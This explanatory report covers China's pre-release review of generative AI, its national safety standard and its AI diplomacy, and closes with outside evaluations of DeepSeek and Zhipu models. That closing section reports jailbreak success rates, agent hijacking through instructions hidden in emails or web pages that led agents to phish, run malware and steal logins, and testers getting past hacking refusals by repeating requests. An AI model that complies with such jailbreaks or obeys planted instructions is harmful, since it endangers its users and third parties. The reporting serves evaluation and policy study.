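# China in international AI safety diplomacy: its review of generative AI, its stance on global safety, and the prospects for agreement

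## How China makes AI rules, and what AI safety diplomacy is

AI safety diplomacy is the effort by governments, along with scientists and companies, to agree on how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. China matters to this effort because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and because a system built in one country can help someone break into a power grid in another.

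Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to submit many kinds of chatbot and image generator to a government regulator for review before public release. In international talks, Chinese diplomats call for worldwide governance of AI and insist that each state set its own rules. Beijing and Washington agreed in 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI, and as of early December Xi Jinping and Donald Trump are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

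### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of AI policy, and state bodies turn it into rules. The Party's most powerful members sit on the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and on its much smaller Standing Committee. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Xi Jinping spoke after a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, reports that Xi called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction and for better regulatory institutions. He also called for a concentrated push on advanced chips and basic software, and admitted that China still had weaknesses in core technologies.

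Lower-level officials repeat such phrases. Six months later, a spokesman for the legislature previewed an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, and China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) described the amendment's aim with the same three adjectives. The Party also has a formal say over the legislative calendar. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the Party's Central Committee approved the 2026 legislative plan before the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it. The plan includes a promise to speed up comprehensive AI legislation.

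Most of the rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes as the Party's main internet regulator. According to his *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), the CAC's first AI regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required evaluations meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Extreme risks played almost no part. The CAC therefore approached generative AI as an agency that polices online content. It is both a Party and a state body. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists it among the law's principal drafters under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

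Several ministries also shape AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, and in 2026 it issued trial rules on ethics review with ten other departments. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy. Its expert committee wrote in 2021 that AI must always stay under human control, two years before Xi took up the same idea, and one of its vice ministers represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China at the United Nations. Foreign negotiators who meet Chinese diplomats are therefore not talking to the agency that reviews the models. The Commerce Ministry became involved in October 2026, when it and the science ministry proposed restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes. Sheehan notes that parts of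 the Chinese state compete for leadership on AI governance.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, works out the technical details of the country's AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body.

### Laws, measures and standards

In China, the National People's Congress, which is the legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. Of these laws, the Cybersecurity Law bears most directly on AI. The Standing Committee amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and raised the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million yuan to 10 million (about US$1.43 million), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

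A departmental measure ranks lower. One or more ministries issue it on their own authority, without a vote in the legislature, but it still binds companies. The Interim Measures are departmental measures, as are the rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023), labels for AI-generated content (2025) and human-like companion services (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators make a narrow rule for each technology as it appears. The approach is quick, and it explains why China has so many AI rules but no general AI law. In November 2026 the planning agency held a press conference on the new five-year plan, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up work on a general law. Scholars have published drafts of such a law, including one from the Chinese Academy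 of Social Sciences with a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI, but the drafts have no legal force.

China's national standards are either mandatory (coded GB), such as the one on labeling AI-generated content, or recommended (GB/T), which cannot be enforced on their own. The distinction is weaker in practice. The main security standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended, but it contains guidance on the filing that a provider makes to the authorities before release. A company could in theory depart from the standard, but it would then have to satisfy the reviewers in some other way.

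The 2025 amendment first brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law, in a new Article 20. Lawyers disagree about how important it is. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call it the "statutory bedrock" of the AI regime, while Legal 500's guide notes that it creates no detailed duties for companies. The second reading fits the chronology better, because the Interim Measures had already been in force for more than two years. Article 20 matters more here because of a translation problem.

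### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" (protection from accidents and general harm) and "security" (protection from an adversary). Sheehan explains that in Chinese writing about AI, *anquan* can refer to the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers, the protection of models from hackers, or the control of politically sensitive content.

The choice between "safety" and "security" changes how a clause in Article 20 reads in English. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), which the legislature carries on its English website, has "safety supervision" instead. Other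 translators are also split. DLA Piper has "safety oversight", and LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) has "security regulation". A diplomat who reads Xinhua's version would suppose that the law provides for something like the oversight of aircraft or medicines, while CSET's version suggests a mandate to guard the state and its networks against threats.

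The law's context favours "security". Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the statute as "a fundamental national security law", and Article 13 forbids people to use networks to incite subversion or separatism. But context can also favour "safety". In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set out economic and social policy, called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Party's own English. The clause came after food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on disasters and emergencies, and the Party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though later commentaries left unclear which ones.

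Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), warns against taking comfort from a pledge on *anquan* ("AI safety and security" in its English version) that leading Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Some Western analysts took the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risks. Colville compares it with standards that the CAC released three months later. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to those standards, which list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. He infers that the pledge puts political security first too.

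That inference is slightly too strong, because a company can test for censored topics and for help with weapons under the same heading. Still, Colville's evidence is better than Sheehan's in one respect, because it concerns tests that companies have to run, whereas the Third Plenum clause was a statement of intent. With any Chinese document on AI *anquan*, it makes sense to look for the list of risks that the word covers.

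### Cyber sovereignty

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that each state has the right to govern the internet, and by extension AI, within its borders without interference from other states. Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Law lists protecting "cyberspace sovereignty" among the law's purposes. Article 8 commits China to a "multilateral, democratic, and transparent" system of governing cyberspace. "Multilateral" here means that governments make the decisions. The United States and its allies have traditionally preferred a system in which companies, engineers and civil society groups also take part.

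On this view, a state can consistently defend its own rules and call for global governance, as long as the global rules come from governments that have consented to them. This is why China favors the United Nations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that in 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu affirmed China's support for the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States does not speak of cyber sovereignty, but it protects its freedom of action just as closely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt at "centralized control and global governance of AI".

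China's own rules also reach beyond its borders. Before 2026, the Cybersecurity Law allowed the authorities to pursue people abroad who attacked China's critical infrastructure. Since it was amended, the law has covered any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, with sanctions if the consequences are grave.

### The terms of AI safety

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the threshold changes every few months. China's export proposal of October 2026 contains a rough legal definition. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the proposal would cover models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage.

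Severe risks are harms on a very large scale: help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or people losing control of an AI system. Scientists disagree about how likely these harms are and how soon they could happen, and some policy experts regard the whole subject as a distraction from harms that AI already causes. The Chinese government no longer treats the subject as a foreign concern. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson defending the export proposal cited, among other reasons, attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state actors and the need to keep AI under human control. Such risks cross borders easily, especially with open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models, and no government can recall the copies.

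An AI safety institute is a body, usually part of a government, that tests frontier models for these risks and develops better ways to test them. Britain and the United States founded the first two in 2023. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that the American institute set out to build a global network of similar bodies. In early 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, which was presented as the country's counterpart, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) suggests that the new name may signal a narrower purpose, so English usage now has an ambiguity between safety and security similar to that of *anquan*.

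Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy or hide, and the computers that train it are in private buildings on some state's territory. Any serious check therefore requires a government to show outsiders things that it is entitled to keep private under cyber sovereignty. American companies also have secrets to protect.

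### The terms of diplomacy

Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, take place between people who can speak for their governments. One example is the first intergovernmental AI dialogue between China and Britain, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* covers. Track 2 talks bring together scientists, scholars and former officials, who cannot make commitments for their governments. The best-known Track 2 talks on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists first met in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed the recommendations, as did the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer.

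Such statements carry more weight in China than private opinion because, as Sheehan observes, senior academics there have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers and fill the government's advisory bodies. Gao Wen, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risks from AI, had lectured to the Politburo.

The outcomes of talks also vary in force. A declaration records what governments say they believe or intend. The Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, which China, the United States and others signed in 2023, placed no new requirements on any of them. Sheehan points out that fear of exclusion from international rule-making gave Chinese officials another reason to sign. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates obligations in international law, but it need not include verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, binds its members but has no inspectors.

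In 2024 Sheehan thought a binding agreement on frontier AI was unlikely, and saw more room for narrow technical cooperation. He cited a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", a deliberately modest aim.

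Even that requires the two governments to recognise a common threat. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, told visiting business leaders that he welcomed their support for a new world AI organisation, with a view to "safeguarding common security". The Chinese state has so far reviewed AI mainly for its own domestic security. The cases need to show whether it can also be a partner in reducing risks that cross borders.

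## The 2023 Interim Measures: China's review of generative AI before release

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI and invited comments. The draft would have required every company to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI product to the public (English translation in DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023). The final text, the Interim Measures, appeared on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. According to the order that issued it, the CAC had approved the text by 23 May, and six other bodies had agreed to it, including the planning agency and the ministries of science and industry. Those three exist largely to promote technology and growth, which may explain why the final text is less strict on companies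 than the draft in most respects.

### What changed between April and July

The draft's Article 6 applied to every public service. Article 17 of the final text covers only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms. Article 17 does not itself require them to do either before launch, or to send the assessment to the CAC.

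The rules on accuracy also became more realistic. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", and providers had to be able to ensure the truth, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Language models regularly produce false statements, so the draft, read literally, would have made every chatbot unlawful. The final text requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and data quality. It also drops a three-month deadline for retraining a model that has produced banned content, a duty to collect users' real identities, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, now determine the penalties. Where those laws do not cover a violation, the authorities can warn a company and, in serious cases, suspend its service.

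The change in scope is harder to judge because the draft is ambiguous. In DigiChina's English translation, it applies to "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. Article 2 of the final text removed the ambiguity by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

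Companies gained much less on political content. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", a set of official slogans that includes patriotism and harmony, and lists forbidden content. The final list drops the draft's vague ban on anything that might upset economic or social order, but adds bans on content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image. Article 14 also created a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

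### Which services count

The CAC defined the phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation in rules of November 2018, before ChatGPT was released. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates the definition. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services, plus any other service that gives people a channel for public opinion or could incite them to "engage in specific activities". Companies running such services had to assess, among other things, how they verified users' identities, what logs they kept, and whether they could help the police and state security bodies. China Media Project read the 2018 rules as an attempt to prepare for and neutralise shocks from new technologies.

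A chatbot fits this definition awkwardly, because it talks to one person at a time and its users cannot organise a protest through it as they could in a chat group. The CAC has nevertheless read the phrase broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise, 2024), a ChinaTalk article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, found that the model review generally applied to all public-facing generative AI, whether people reached it through a chat window or a programming interface. Some interviewees thought that it also covered products meant only for businesses. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists translation tools, coding assistants and AI functions in cars among the products that may need review. Sabio's firm sells help with filing, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but his list agrees with what the lawyers described.

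### One provider's path through filing

If a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to release it to the public, it contacts the provincial office of the CAC and obtains a filing form, according to the city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The company also learns what the reviewers expect through this early contact, since, as Sabio notes, no single public checklist covers every province.

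The company then assesses its own service and writes a security assessment report. It also assembles its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It gives reviewers two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without. Reviewers can compare the two to see whether an acceptable answer comes from the model or from a filter that blocked a worse one.

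The provincial office reads the documents and tests the service. If it is dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran tests, while others said that they only forwarded documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide confirms that the office in Guangdong province does test. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies.

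Once the province is satisfied, it passes the case to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to file again from the start. One that passes receives a filing number, which it displays in its product, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

Estimates of how long filing takes differ. The Beijing authorities said in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Sabio warns that a full filing can take several months, particularly if the authorities ask for repeated tests. Beijing may be faster than other places because it has more practice. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts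 the city's share of the country's filed models at 30 percent.

After the listing, the company must update its filing when the details change, and the national standard calls for a new in-house assessment after every "important" update to the model. The standard does not define "important". This gap is significant because developers may release several versions a year, and a new version can have abilities that the reviewers of the old one never saw.

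### Registration and the separate algorithm filing

Registration is for a company that builds an application on another company's filed model, which reviewers have already examined. An example is a travel app that sends its users' questions to Alibaba's Qwen. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company submits much the same papers as for a filing, but no security assessment report, and receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

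Whether a company can register or needs a full filing depends on who controls the model. According to Sabio, a company can write its own instructions for a filed model and still use registration. If it retrains the model, or downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, it will probably need a full filing. An application that relies on an unfiled foreign model generally cannot register, which pushes foreign companies towards Chinese models for their products in China.

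The algorithm filing is older and has a different purpose. It began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave a company ten working days after launch to report its algorithm through a CAC website. The company explains how the algorithm works and submits a self-assessment. The deepfake rules extended this procedure to synthetic content and to firms that supply the technology to others, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains. Baidu therefore has two algorithm filings for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer app and website and another for the version it sells to businesses. Bit Wise's sources regarded the algorithm filing as largely a formality. Many chatbots need both procedures, a combination Chinese lawyers call "double filing".

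### Law on paper and law in practice

Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions a security assessment and the algorithm filing, but no separate filing for large models, no test accounts and no second review in Beijing. The 2018 rules require a report before a new service goes online, but they let the company assess itself and have local internet regulators and the police read the report. For generative AI, the CAC built a stricter procedure and took sole charge of it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice started first and that formal law-making may follow later.

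Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many companies now only register their assessments with local offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since both the province and the central CAC can reject a service after testing it. Zhang's description does fit registration and the algorithm filing, so part of the disagreement may come from similar names for different procedures.

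Unlike ordinary licensing, the review has no permanent rejection. A company that does not pass changes its model and reapplies, and some may repeat this for a long time. The government publishes neither a list of rejected services nor its reasons for rejecting them, so outsiders cannot tell which problems delay approval.

Because the review depends so much on how the CAC conducts it, the agency can change it without a new law. It could add tests for severe risks or simplify the procedure. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce costs for companies.

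### What the national standard tests

The national standard behind the review, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation. The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document published by the standards committee TC260 in February 2024. The standard's drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and AI companies such as DeepSeek.

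The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as the theft of trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with special safety needs, such as medical advice. The list does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control. A reviewer might fit some of these under promotion of terrorism or danger to national security, but the standard gives no guidance on how to test for them.

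The checks begin with training data. Before a company collects material from a source, such as a website, it examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means it falls under the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, at least 96 percent must be clean. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98 percent must be clean.

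For the finished model, the company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

- a general bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks
- a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- a bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs

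The last bank penalises models that refuse anything that mentions politics, which is the easiest way to pass a censorship test. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and updates it weekly. The standard also includes some ordinary computer security. Developers must check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and must keep training systems separate from those that serve users.

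### How much a service can get wrong

Suppose a tester draws the minimum of 1,000 questions from the general bank and reads the chatbot's answers. At least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks, so the chatbot can give 100 bad answers and still pass. An automated check of at least 1,000 questions has the same threshold. The tester then draws 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions from the bank it should refuse, so it may wrongly answer up to 15. It may also needlessly refuse up to 15 questions, or 5 percent, from the bank it should answer.

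The allowance of a hundred bad answers in a thousand, surprisingly generous for a government so concerned with content, is less generous than it looks. The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's answers before filtering, and the company's filters should stop some of the bad ones from reaching users. The questions are also designed to draw out bad answers, and ordinary users presumably ask fewer such questions.

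The threshold has a more serious weakness. It is an average over all the risks, so a chatbot could fail every question about incitement to subversion and still meet both pass rates. The standard requires only 50 questions on that risk in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A chatbot that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on subversion out of 500, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a chatbot is allowed to answer 15 questions that it should have refused.

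The CAC seems very unlikely to approve such a chatbot, so the official testers probably apply stricter standards. Bit Wise reports that the CAC has published nothing on what it tests. The scoring method matters more for severe risks. If TC260 added help with biological weapons as a thirty-second risk, with the minimum of 20 questions, a model that gave dangerous help every time would lose about one percentage point from its overall score. A useful test for that risk would need a separate threshold that allows almost no failures.

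The two refusal banks also make it harder for outsiders to measure political censorship. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that "obviously" invite illegal content and to answer all others, but the company decides which questions go into which bank. It could put a question about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 into either bank, or leave it out of both, so a model can refuse many such questions and still pass. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a keyword filter, and users of the public chatbot cannot easily tell which. Outsiders can run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's, without the company's filters and compare its answers with the chatbot's.

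### How many services have passed

The CAC's running totals show how quickly the review has grown. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports the figure for 2023, and *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (Digital Policy Alert, 2024) reports those for the end of 2024. The 2025 figures come from *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (MLex, 2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). Sabio gives the most recent totals and attributes them to the CAC.

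| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

Sabio's numbers are plausible. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings for January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 for March and April, which brings the total to 868. To reach 988, the CAC would have had to accept 120 more in May and June, somewhat more than the roughly 103 it accepted every two months in the second half of 2025.

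These are counts of services, including phone assistants and industry-specific tools, and only a few come near the frontier. The totals also do not give a pass rate. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed filing, but Bit Wise points out that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to launch a public service.

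### What the review does not reach

A Chinese company can train a model of any size and use it internally indefinitely without filing it. Article 2 exempts research and internal use, and neither the Interim Measures nor the standard sets a threshold for computing power or ability above which a company must notify the CAC. This is sensible for political content, since a model that only employees can use will not sway the public. But it leaves severe risks unreviewed at an important stage, because a developer's staff could lose control of a system, or a thief could steal it, before the company applies to release anything.

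Services offered only abroad are also outside the review, because the Interim Measures protect the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. If a foreign service reaches mainland users and breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have it blocked under Article 20. Foreign companies can also go through the review. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on the user's device had completed filing, and Sabio reports that Apple Intelligence was among them.

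The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight models. They apply to those who use generative AI "to provide services", and on an ordinary reading, a developer who posts a model's trained parameters (its weights) online is not generating content for anyone. The duty falls on whoever uses the weights to offer a public service in China, which is consistent with Sabio's advice that such a company needs its own filing. The text therefore seems not to cover publishing weights, although the CAC has read other terms broadly and could do so here.

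A developer that publishes a model's weights often also runs a chatbot, which needs a filing. DeepSeek's service was on the CAC's list by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). But the Interim Measures do not require a developer to wait for that filing before publishing the weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards that the reviewers tested.

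### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In practice, the amended Cybersecurity Law may affect the review mainly through its higher fines. The Interim Measures rely on that law, among others, for their penalties, so the higher fines apply to any AI provider whose offence falls under it. The amended law did not write the filing procedure into statute.

Regulators have also added rules for particular uses. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must manage security from deployment to the end of the service and may not pass users' conversations to third parties. These measures address emotional dependence, which the 31 risks barely cover. A lonely person can become dependent on a companion even if all its answers are polite and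 lawful.

Enforcement has increased too. The CAC ran a national campaign against misuse of AI applications in 2026, and Sabio lists failure to file or register among the campaign's targets. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in the first phase the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is about nine times the total of filed services and registered applications at the end of June. Many of these products may have broken other rules, such as those on labelling, but the figure suggests that a large part of the market operates outside the review.

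Neither the Interim Measures nor GB/T 45654-2025 has a separate category for frontier models or for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent can do harm through its actions, such as deleting files or breaking into a network, even if everything it writes is acceptable. The standard's question banks would not detect such harm.

### Censorship or a basis for safety testing

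There is strong evidence that the review is a system of censorship. Its legal trigger comes from rules on public opinion, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content to be the main concern. The standard's quotas also suggest that the test was not designed mainly to prevent accidents. Each risk in the first two groups, on socialist values and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions in the general bank, while each of the others needs only 20. The minimum requirements for blocked keywords and for questions the model should refuse apply only to the first two groups.

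The review also gives the Chinese state access, authority and experience that any regulator of frontier AI would need. Officials see a model before the public does, can test it without its filters, and can send it back for changes. They have carried out hundreds of such reviews. Bit Wise suggests that this kind of licensing system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks.

The case for a useful capacity is good on access and authority but weak on expertise. A reader with a list of rules can check whether an answer insults a national hero. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, and measuring its skill at hacking requires realistic computer networks for it to attack. The standard requires neither. CSET's translators also doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter demands when Chinese companies compete so fiercely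 and release new models so quickly.

The number of filings makes the problem worse. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, when fewer than 200 services had passed, that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. The aim was to reduce the workload, but the change would also give reviewers more time for the most capable systems. Its effect on severe risks would depend on how the CAC defined "high-risk", because a popular chatbot with modest abilities could rank above a much more capable model that few people use.

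## DeepSeek: a Chinese model under outside testing

DeepSeek is a good test of what China's review achieves, because its chatbot has passed the review and anyone can download the model behind it. The company began in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and released its first models that November. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It released an update, R1-0528, and another model, V3.1, later that year, followed by V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek publishes the weights of all these models.

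### The filed service and the published weights

DeepSeek had completed its filing by the end of March 2025, but the public registers do not show whether or when reviewers examined R1. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the CAC's registers list model families rather than versions, so V3 and R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry, which dates from the first filing. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted only three DeepSeek entries in April 2025 across the algorithm register and the newer register of generative AI services, compared with 66 for Alibaba and its affiliates.

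The filing covers the service that DeepSeek runs for the mainland public. Abroad, many people instead use the weights on their own computers or through companies that host them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek, held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems.

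Government testers outside China have also worked mainly with the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which grew out of the American AI safety institute, downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI's scores therefore measure what a foreign user gets from the weights, not the filtered chatbot that passed the review in China.

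### Harmful requests and hijacked agents

The first widely reported test came within weeks of R1's release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. R1 complied with all 50, and its answers included instructions for cybercrime, according to Fortune (2025). Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about unsafe models. The sample was small, but R1 is unlikely to have failed all 50 tests by chance.

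CAISI published a much larger evaluation in September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, still responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges from the evaluation, 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

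CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent abandons its user's task and follows those instructions instead. Agents built on R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, since it would be the same if the rates were 12 percent and 1 percent or 60 percent and 5 percent.

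CAISI has an interest in these results. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers the export controls on chips. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". This does not make the numbers wrong, and CAISI's later work includes findings that do not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks.

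CAISI's May evaluation of V4 Pro reported no tests of the model's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, provides some evidence about them. V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

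CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, also from July 2026, is the most detailed on safeguards, and its results are more mixed. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released this open-weight model in June. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly available hijacking attack CAISI tried. However, when an automated system tailored attacks to each model, they worked on GLM-5.2 sooner than on closed American models.

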